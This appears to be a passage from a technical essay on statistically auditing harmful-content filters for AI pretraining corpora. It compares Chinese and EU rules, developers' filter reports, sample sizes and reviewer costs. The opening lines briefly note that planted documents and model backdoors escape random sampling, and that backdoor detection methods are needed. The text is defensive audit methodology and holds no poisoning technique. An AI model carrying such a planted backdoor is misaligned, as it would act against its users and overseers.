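Planted documents are too rare for any of these samples to catch. GB/T 45652 recommends that developers detect and remove them, but makes this an optional part of the assessment. GB/T 45654 requires developers to inspect the model regularly for backdoors. This is more promising than random reading, but it depends on having a method that can find backdoors.

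### Limits for each source

A developer must check a random sample of a source before collecting data from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not use the source. A source can be a single website or an entire public dataset. Judging sources separately is sensible because a bad website could otherwise go unnoticed among a large amount of clean text.

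GB/T 45654 gives no sample size for checking whether more than 5% of a source is harmful. If a developer reads 20 pages from each website and accepts up to one harmful page, a site where 10% of the pages are harmful passes 39% of the time. If the developer reads 100 pages and accepts up to five harmful ones, the site passes 6% of the time. Reading 100 pages from each of 10,000 websites would mean reading a million pages, so developers will mostly rely on keywords and classifiers, which the standard allows. Assessors then examine at least 10% of the developer's records. They can confirm that the developer rejected every source with a recorded rate above 5%, but they can't tell whether the recorded rates are right.

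The rule for data that people have labelled to teach a model particular tasks is stricter and vaguer. Developers must sample every batch by hand and discard any batch in which they find illegal or unhealthy content. The standard again sets no minimum sample size, and a batch is more likely to pass if developers read fewer items. If 1% of the items in a batch are harmful, the batch passes 82% of the time when people read 20 items and 5% of the time when they read 300.

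### How binding the Chinese checks are

The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, and the 4,000-item check in GB/T 45654 is in an appendix of reference methods. The main text requires developers to filter all training data but doesn't set the 96% limit. GB/T 45652 has the same numbers in its main text, in the chapter on evaluation methods. The 2024 document was firmer, requiring developers to carry out the check and submit the results when they registered a service with the authorities. According to its text, GB/T 45654 also supports registration, so moving the numbers to an appendix may change little in practice if officials still expect them.

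TC260's 2024 procedure didn't stop developers from drawing new samples until one passed. It let them assess themselves, provided that the people responsible signed the report, but it didn't say who should choose the random seed or require developers to report earlier failures. A corpus in which 4.5% of the documents are bad has only a 7% chance of passing once, but a developer who draws ten new samples has about a 50% chance that at least one will pass. Fixing the list of documents before drawing the seed, and counting every attempt, would add almost no work.

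### What developers have measured

Developers' reports give more detail about filters than the Chinese standards require, but less about what the filters missed. None of the five reports in the table gives a rate of remaining harmful content based on people reading a random sample of the retained documents.

| Project | What the developer checked | How it chose the documents | Corpus rate that the result can estimate |
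|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Synthetic documents, and an unstated number of flagged ones | A model wrote the synthetic ones | None |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 30,330 labelled test documents | Mostly papers and rewritten papers, plus web pages that the filter had flagged | Over-removal, by a model's judgment |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 529 documents labelled by hand | By subject | None |
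| Minder and colleagues | 1,975 documents, re-labelled by a model | From those the filter had flagged | Over-removal, by a model's judgment |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | No figures for its safety filters | Not applicable | None |

Chen and colleagues had no labelled data, so they generated synthetic documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary biology and chemistry questions, and a version without safety training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from a test of weapons-related knowledge. On these documents, the classifier they chose for filtering had an F1 score of 0.94, which is consistent with any recall from 89% to 100%. Even if real documents resembled the synthetic ones, the filter could have missed anywhere from none to about 45,000 of the harmful documents in a corpus that contained 400,000 of them. The team's own results suggest that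 real documents differ from the synthetic ones, since adding the classifier with the best score made the filter worse.

Chen and colleagues also read some of the documents the filter flagged and found that they matched the intended target. This is encouraging evidence about over-removal, but they don't state how many they read. If they had read 100 flagged documents at random and found all of them correct, they could have reported an over-removal rate below 3%. Ten correct documents would only have shown that the rate was below 26%.

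O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list much more carefully. They took the keywords from one set of papers, adjusted the list on a second set and measured its recall on a third. They kept all rewritten versions of a paper in the same set, so the list couldn't do well just because its makers had used another version of a test paper. Because the test included so many harmful documents, the margin of error on the 98% recall is only about a quarter of a percentage point, or about half a point if the list always caught or missed all versions of a paper together. That precision doesn't apply to ordinary web pages.

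Their published figures also suggest that the keyword list may remove too much. Before the team added web pages, the test set had 12,884 harmless documents, mostly general biology papers and rewritten versions of them. A precision of 58% and a recall of 98% imply that the list flagged about 6,860 of these, or 53%. That is above the candidate rejectable loss for harmless biology and medicine, which was 30% of the field. The loss across the whole field is probably lower than 53%, because ordinary web pages about biology use fewer technical terms than papers do. Still, if a filter removes about half of the harmless biology papers, the documents it discards need a closer look.

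Money is unlikely to explain the missing human sample. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models under a $476,000 computing contract. At $25 an hour, reading 9,200 retained documents in full would have cost about $15,000, or 3% of the contract, not including specialists' pay for checking the flags.

### Testing a filter on the documents that shaped it

The keyword list in *Alignment Pretraining* caught all 230 target documents in its test set, but the team designed it to do so while removing less than 10% of the training data. The result therefore can't show how many other target documents the list misses, or that its recall is above 98%.

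If the 230 had been new documents, drawn at random from all the target documents in the corpus, the rule of three would have put recall above 98.7%. The team could have obtained a weaker but valid result by adjusting the list on 115 of the documents and testing it on the other 115. If the list had caught all of the second group, its recall would have been above 97.4% for documents of that kind. The choice of documents would still have been a problem, because most came from web pages containing science-fiction terms, a discussion site about AI safety and a collection of AI safety literature. A news story that describes a dangerous robot without using any of the usual terms would be less likely to appear in such a set, and the list would also be less likely to catch it.

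This matters less for the team's purpose than it would for a safety guarantee, because removing most of the text about AI was enough to show how that text affects a model. On one set of questions, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one. The team also acknowledges that such a keyword list is probably unsuitable for commercial training. A developer who copied the list and repeated the 100% figure would be claiming much more than the experiment supports.

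The list's mistakes are easier to see. It removes any document that contains both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous". The removed documents that the team prints include a report on a public discussion of military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on networking. The filter discarded about 46.5 billion tokens, and nobody has reported what share of them it was meant to remove. Reading a sample of the discarded documents for a few days would give a good estimate.

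### What audits of flagged documents leave out

The audit by Minder and colleagues covered only flagged documents, so it did not count the harmful documents the classifier missed, and there could be many. About 95% of documents scored below their threshold, which is roughly 475 million in a corpus of 500 million. If one in 1,000 of those was harmful, the classifier missed 475,000.

The cheapest improvement would have been to have Claude label some of the unflagged documents too. The classifier rated 8.2% of the documents as mild, just below the threshold, and most of the harmful documents it missed are probably in that group. A sample of 1,000 from that group and 3,000 from the rest would have roughly tripled the size of the audit, and a model can label 4,000 documents for a few dollars. The larger audit would still have covered only the harm that Claude recognises. Human reviewers checked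 83 of the short comments that a language model had written about the documents. Minder and colleagues used those reviews to calibrate an automatic judge, which agreed with the reviewers about 80% of the time on whether to accept a comment. They don't report a similar comparison for Claude's harm ratings.

Over-flagging also did less harm in their main experiment than it would in an ordinary filter. They kept the flagged documents and added comments to them, so a false alarm only put an unnecessary comment on a harmless page. A missed document received no comment unless it was in the random sample of benign ones. A low threshold therefore made sense, but it would be harder to defend for deleting text, which the team did in effect when they trained a comparison model on none of the flagged documents.

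The report on Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters that Reflection released openly, gives the least information about harm. Its section on safety filtering includes no error rates, sample sizes or audit. Reflection plans to include detection tailored to individual harms in future filtering, which suggests that the current filter had no separate component for subjects such as dangerous biology.

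The same team measured its quality filters in detail. For each subject area, it drew a uniform random sample of thousands of web documents and had a language model score them from 0 to 4. It then judged each candidate filter by

(average score of what it keeps − average score of everything) / share of tokens it removes.

A filter that removes text at random gets a score of about zero. The team also tested a standard set of filtering rules on its final collections of web pages about science, code and mathematics. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens, so the team changed its procedure to avoid losing that much useful text.

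The developers could also have checked the same documents for harm. If a model had checked 5,000 random documents from one area after filtering and found none harmful, that would have put an upper bound of 0.06% on the share of documents in that area with harm that it can recognise. *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore provides good evidence that developers can sample huge corpora when they want to know how a filter performs. So far, they have had a stronger reason to measure lost quality than remaining harm.

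### When a small check is badly wrong

Even when people read a random sample, the error rate they report can be misleading. TACRED is a dataset of about 106,000 sentences, labelled with the relations between the people and organisations they mention. Its makers checked 300 random examples and found that 6.7% of the labels were wrong. A later team relabelled the whole dataset and concluded that 23.9% were wrong.

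Chance error from the small sample can't explain a gap this large. Twenty errors in 300 give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 10%. If the true rate had been 23.9%, the first check should have found about 72, and the probability of finding 20 or fewer is practically zero. The two teams must have judged the labels differently. People asked whether a given label is right may accept doubtful cases that they would have labelled differently themselves, and the later team also used revised definitions of some relations.

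Reading 3,000 examples in the original way would have narrowed the interval to about 6% to 8% and made the wrong answer look more certain. In a corpus audit, extra money is better spent on having a second group judge a few hundred of the same documents without seeing the filter's decision or the first group's verdicts. If the two groups find very different rates, the auditor should rewrite the definition before anyone reads thousands more documents.

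Small samples are a problem too. Klie and colleagues observe that people who check labels usually choose a small sample and mostly don't justify its size. Of the 591 papers introducing text datasets that they surveyed, most described good or excellent quality control, but they rated the effort in 30% as subpar and found that mistakes in calculating error rates were common. Many of the datasets had errors in several percent of their labels. At the much lower rates that matter in a filtered corpus, a sample of 300 would be nearly useless.

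### European rules on describing filters

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they selected, cleaned and filtered it. The European Commission's template for a public summary of the data also includes a section for the measures a developer took to remove illegal content. Neither sets a number of documents to read or a maximum share of harmful documents. For AI systems in high-risk uses, the Act requires datasets to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", but it sets no maximum error rate, so no sample can show that a dataset fails this requirement.

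Unlike the Chinese standards, this approach doesn't impose one limit on very different harms. But a developer can describe a filter accurately without knowing whether it works. European regulators could keep this flexibility and learn much more by requiring developers to report four numbers for each pile: its size, how many random documents people read, how many of those were harmful or wrongly removed, and what share of control documents the readers caught.

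## Three complete audits at three reviewer budgets

A hundred hours of reading is enough to measure how much harmless text a filter removes, but not to show that the text it keeps meets a strict limit on dangerous knowledge. The three audits below all test the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues, with budgets of 100 hours, one reader-year (1,500 hours), and 20 reader-years.

All three audits assume that readers finish 15.6 documents an hour and recognise 80% of the harmful ones, and that specialists clear every false alarm. The 80% is a more optimistic assumption than the 70% from the simulated baggage search. The auditor draws each document individually from the complete lists and mixes the two piles into one stream.

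The table uses median US hourly pay from May 2025, which was $24.58 for proofreaders and $42.30 for microbiologists, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Employers also pay for leave, insurance and taxes. Wages make up 68.5% of what private employers spend on full-time staff, according to the Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), so the full cost is about 1.46 times the pay.

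| | 100 hours | One reader-year | 20 reader-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded documents read | 400 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Retained documents read | 1,160 | 22,400 | 458,000 |
| Margin on over-removal, perfect readers | ±4.9 points | ±3.1 points | ±1.0 point |
| Margin on over-removal, 80% sensitivity | ±5.9 points | ±3.7 points | ±1.2 points |
| Upper limit on residual harm if readers find none | 0.32% | 0.017% | 0.0008% |
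| Harmful documents that could remain | 1.2 million | 63,000 | 3,100 |
| Pay, proofreaders | $2,500 | $37,000 | $737,000 |
| Full cost, proofreaders | $3,600 | $54,000 | $1.08 million |
| Full cost, microbiologists | $6,200 | $93,000 | $1.85 million |

In the middle column, 22,400 readings at 80% sensitivity are equivalent to 17,920 perfect ones, so the limit on residual harm is 3/17,920, or 0.017%. Almost all of the reading goes to the retained pile because harmful documents are so rare there. If the auditor read only 400 discarded documents in the one-year audit and moved the other 600 readings to the retained pile, the limit would fall only from 0.0167% to 0.0163%.

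The margins on over-removal widen because the auditor has to correct for the harmful documents that readers miss. If the true rate is 56%, these readers will report about 65%. If they catch 75% or 85% of the harmful documents, rather than the share the auditor assumed, the corrected rate should have been 53% or 59%. Reading more discarded documents doesn't remove this error. Reducing it to one point, which would suit the largest budget, takes about 1,900 control documents, ten times the roughly 190 available from the keyword list's test set.

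The one-year audit costs about 11% of O'Brien and colleagues' $476,000 computing contract, and the largest audit costs more than twice the contract. These figures include only the hours spent reading. An employee paid for 2,080 hours a year who reads for 1,500 of them costs about $75,000. Reading four hours a day, six people would finish the one-year audit in about three months, and 30 people would need a full working year to finish the largest.

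### What 100 hours can decide

The smallest audit is large enough to judge the discarded pile clearly. The candidate limits on over-removal were 60% and 90%. Readers with 80% sensitivity would report these as 68% and 92%. If the auditor fails the pile when readers judge more than 320 of the 400 documents harmless, the risk of a wrong verdict at either limit is negligible. The strong filter passes if its precision is 44% and fails if it is 11.4%.

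A 100-hour audit can read just enough of the retained pile to test for common offensive text. The test allows up to four harmful documents and needs 920 readings if reviewers catch every harmful document, or 1,150 if they catch 80%. The audit has 1,160. It can't test the 0.1% limit for specialist knowledge, because reviewers would find no harmful documents 40% of the time in a sample from a pile at that limit.

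Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a small sample of the documents a search left behind may contain no relevant ones, which makes recall look perfect. If 0.08% of the retained pile is harmful, the 100-hour audit has a 48% chance of finding no harmful documents, in which case the estimated recall is 100%. But at the upper limit of 1.2 million missed documents, recall would be 93% if the filter's precision is 44%, or 76% if it is 11.4%.

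The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a check of roughly this size in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), as part of its rules for searching the parties' electronic documents. According to ACEDS, an expert reads a mixture of 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody reviewed, without being told which are which. At 15.6 documents an hour, this takes 192 hours. The design suits a corpus audit because it covers every route a document can take. But its sample sizes are better suited to lawsuits, where relevant documents are fairly common. If an expert with 80% sensitivity found nothing harmful in a sample of 2,000 retained documents, up to 0.19% of all retained documents could still be harmful.

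### One year of reading, with harmful documents found

A clean sample is unlikely in the one-year audit if the residual-harm rate is 0.08%, the higher estimate for the strong filter. At that rate, the sample would contain about 18 harmful documents, and readers would recognise about 14 of them.

The auditor fixes the plan in advance at 22,400 documents and c = 10. A pile at the rejectable rate of 0.1% passes 3% of the time, and one at the tolerable rate of 0.02% passes 99.9% of the time. A sample of 11,500 with c = 4 would also meet both limits. The extra reading mainly protects developers whose piles are slightly worse than the tolerable rate. Under the larger plan, a pile has at least a 95% chance of passing at rates up to 0.034%, compared with 0.021% under the smaller plan.

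If readers find exactly 14 harmful documents, the pile fails. The estimated rate is 14/17,920, or 0.078%, which is about 293,000 documents, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.043% to 0.131%, or 160,000 to 492,000 documents. The estimate is below the rejectable rate, but the plan required good evidence that the rate was below 0.1%, and 14 harmful documents don't provide it. A developer could still fairly say that the audit hasn't shown the pile to be bad.

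The method of calculating the interval matters at such low rates. Klie and colleagues strongly discourage the textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, because it performs poorly for proportions near zero. Here it would put the upper end at 0.119%, about 45,000 documents too low. For a clean sample it would give an interval of zero width, which would wrongly imply certainty that the pile contained no harm.

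The next table shows what each budget would make of the same pile.

| True rate of 0.08% | 100 hours | One reader-year | 20 reader-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents found, on average | 0.7 | 14 | 293 |
| Number found in the example | 1 | 14 | 293 |
| 95% interval in the example | 0.003% to 0.60% | 0.043% to 0.131% | 0.071% to 0.090% |
| Chance of passing the 0.1% limit | No valid plan | 15% | 99% |

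The same pile usually fails after one reader-year and almost always passes after 20, because the largest audit can allow about 334 harmful documents and still keep the consumer's risk at 5%. A developer who believes that its pile is 0.08% harmful would therefore have to spend another million dollars to show that the rate is below 0.1%. It would probably be better to spend the money on improving the filter, starting with what the developer can learn from the 14 documents.

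The largest audit is also less precise than it looks. Dobi and colleagues report that in many of Pinterest's policy areas, daily changes in the measured rate come less from sampling error than from ambiguous cases and shifts in what people post. They find that extra labels don't make a measurement more convincing when the main weakness is the quality of the decisions. An interval from 0.071% to 0.090% means little if a second team using the same definition would have counted 200 harmful documents instead of 293.

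### Spending part of the year on other checks

In the plain one-year audit, reviewers spend every hour on first readings. In a more useful version, they spend about a sixth of their time on other tasks, and each specialist decision takes ten minutes.

| Task | Documents | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, read by each of six readers | 190 | 73 |
| Seeds for the filter, chosen and checked by specialists | 300 | 50 |
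| Discarded documents, each read by two people | 1,000 | 128 |
| Specialist decisions where those two disagree | 150 | 25 |
| Retained documents with the top 1% of classifier scores | 2,000 | 128 |
| Other retained documents | 16,000 | 1,026 |
| Specialist checks of flagged retained documents | 420 checks | 70 |

At these rates, the full cost rises from $54,000 to about $58,000, because specialists do 145 of the 1,500 hours.

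The allowance of 150 disagreements in 1,000 documents comes from Stranisci and colleagues, whose two students made the same removal decision on 85% of the sentences they read. Their kappa was only 0.46, which implies they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Their sample was full of disputed sentences, so the allowance is probably generous for ordinary discarded documents.

Specialists also check every flag from the retained pile. The 420 checks in the table allow for readers wrongly flagging 1% of harmless documents and for a second specialist rechecking every document the first one confirms.

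The developer has to score the retained documents before dividing them into the two score bands. O'Brien and colleagues ran the classifier on the 8.42% of pretraining documents with two or more listed terms, which took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train one model. At the same rate per document, scoring all the retained documents would take about 2.4%. The auditor can avoid most of that by scoring 10 million random retained documents and drawing both samples from them. This takes less than a thousandth of the training computation and adds only about one percentage point of relative error.

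If the top 1% contains nine tenths of the harmful documents, readers will find about 115 there and one among the other 16,000 documents they read. The estimate is again close to 0.08%, but its relative standard error falls from 26% to 13%, which would otherwise require reading 95,000 random documents. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes the same kind of stratification for social media companies' reports under European law.

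The 95% upper limit improves much less than the estimate, falling only from 0.122% to about 0.11%, so the pile still fails. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from that one low-scoring document, which represents about 29,000 harmful documents in the pile. Without it, the upper limit would have been just under 0.1%. If readers find no harmful documents in either band, the limit is 0.023%, or 87,000 documents, which is worse than the plain audit's 63,000.

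The seeds provide a separate estimate of recall, which the auditor can compare with the estimate from the two piles. Suppose the piles give a recall of 93%, based on about 300,000 missed harmful documents and a precision of 11.4%, but the filter catches all 300 seeds, which suggests a recall above 99%. The seeds were then probably easier to catch than the documents the filter misses, and the auditor should trust the piles.

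### Clustered samples and separate verdicts

The 0.017% limit for a clean one-year audit applies only if the auditor draws documents one at a time. If the auditor instead chooses websites first and takes several pages from each, the limit rises with the design effect. The table again assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.2.

| How the auditor draws the 22,400 documents | Upper limit if readers find none | Harmful documents that could remain |
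|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.017% | 63,000 |
| 5 from each site | 0.030% | 113,000 |
| 20 from each site | 0.080% | 301,000 |
| 100 from each site | 0.35% | 1.3 million |

With 100 pages from each site, a year of reading proves slightly less than 100 hours of reading documents drawn one at a time.

Separate verdicts also require a lot of reading. If the auditor divides the 22,400 documents equally among ten sources, each gets 2,240, and finding nothing harmful in a source's sample puts an upper bound of 0.17% on its harmful share. For all ten bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each must rise to 0.30%. Both figures exceed the 0.1% limit. Meeting that limit for all ten sources at once would require reading about 66,000 documents, or 2.8 reader-years of work, even if readers found nothing harmful.

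*SemReuse* (2026), a paper on certifying reused results in database searches, addresses a similar problem with results from several sources by dividing the total allowance for error before sampling. It then pools the remaining sources under a single limit instead of giving each its own, but records which source each item came from. A corpus auditor with one reader-year can likewise give a single verdict on the whole pile and list the harmful documents by source. If nine of the 14 harmful documents came from one source that made up a tenth of the pile, the developer would have a strong reason to commission a separate audit of that source.

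### If the assumptions are wrong

Reviewer sensitivity is the assumption most likely to be wrong, and an error in it changes every result from the retained pile. The table shows the plain one-year audit recalculated for four values of sensitivity.

| True sensitivity | Upper limit if readers find none | Estimate from 14 finds | Chance that a pile at 0.1% passes with c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.015% | 0.069% | 1% |
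| 80% | 0.017% | 0.078% | 3% |
| 70% | 0.019% | 0.089% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.027% | 0.125% | 44% |

The upper limit for a clean sample changes by less than a factor of two, but the chance of passing a bad pile changes far more. If the auditor believes readers recognise 80% of harmful documents when they recognise only half, the plan offers little protection. Controls reduce this risk but don't remove it. If readers flag 152 of 190 controls, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could be as low as 74%. To keep the consumer's risk below 5% at that lower figure, the auditor can allow only nine harmful documents.

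Reading speed has a simpler effect. If documents are more technical than expected and readers manage only ten an hour, they finish 14,000 retained documents in the year, and the limit for a clean sample rises to 0.027%, the same as if sensitivity had dropped to 50% instead. If they skim 60 an hour and the controls confirm that they still catch half of the harmful documents, they finish 89,000, and the limit falls to 0.007%.

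Errors in the assumed price of labour change only the audit's cost. If specialists were paid $100 an hour, the illustrative rate used earlier, the mixed one-year audit would cost about $63,000 instead of $58,000.

### What the audit report must state

An outsider can't judge a statement such as "experts reviewed 23,400 documents and found few problems". The table lists what the audit report must include, with entries for the plain one-year audit.

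| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Any passage of technical biology covered by WMDP-Bio, with twenty borderline examples and the correct decision for each |
| Filter | Version of the keyword list, its 6,178 terms and the rule of two matches |
| Frame (the list from which the auditor drew) | 409,935,485 documents, of which 34.5 million discarded; published root hash |
| Draw | Single documents at random from each pile; seed from a public lottery after publication of the hash |
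| Plan | n = 22,400 retained documents, c = 10; limits of 0.02% and 0.1%; first attempt |
| Reader error | 152 of 190 controls flagged (80%, interval 74% to 85%); 224 false alarms cleared by specialists |
| Finds | 14 harmful documents among 22,400 retained; 648 apparently harmless among 1,000 discarded |
| Retained pile | Residual-harm rate 0.078%, interval 0.043% to 0.131%, at 80% sensitivity; fail |
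| Discarded pile | Over-removal 56%, interval 52% to 60%, at 80% sensitivity; benign loss 4.9% |
| Not tested | Planted documents, text in other languages, the later training stage, and whether the developer trained on this corpus |

The entry for the filter needs more detail than developers usually give. ACEDS explains that the order in the chicken case requires a party that searches by keyword to disclose, among other things, how the search treats capital letters, synonyms and misspellings. The same details matter for a corpus, because a list that contains "filoviruses" may or may not match "filovirus" or "Filoviruses".

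The raw counts matter more than the rates because readers of the report can use them to recalculate the rates under their own assumptions. Someone who thinks 80% sensitivity is too optimistic can assume 70%, divide 14 by 22,400 and then by 0.7, and get 0.089%. The auditor should also keep the records behind the counts. For each daily measurement, Dobi and colleagues store the sampled items with their weights, every label, and the versions of the policy, prompt and model, so that anyone with access can trace a published figure. A corpus auditor can keep the same records, with each reader's verdicts in place of the model's labels and document hashes in place of any text too dangerous to copy.

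Developers have the least incentive to fill in the last row, but it can be short. Minder and colleagues acknowledged in one sentence that they had not measured what their classifier missed.
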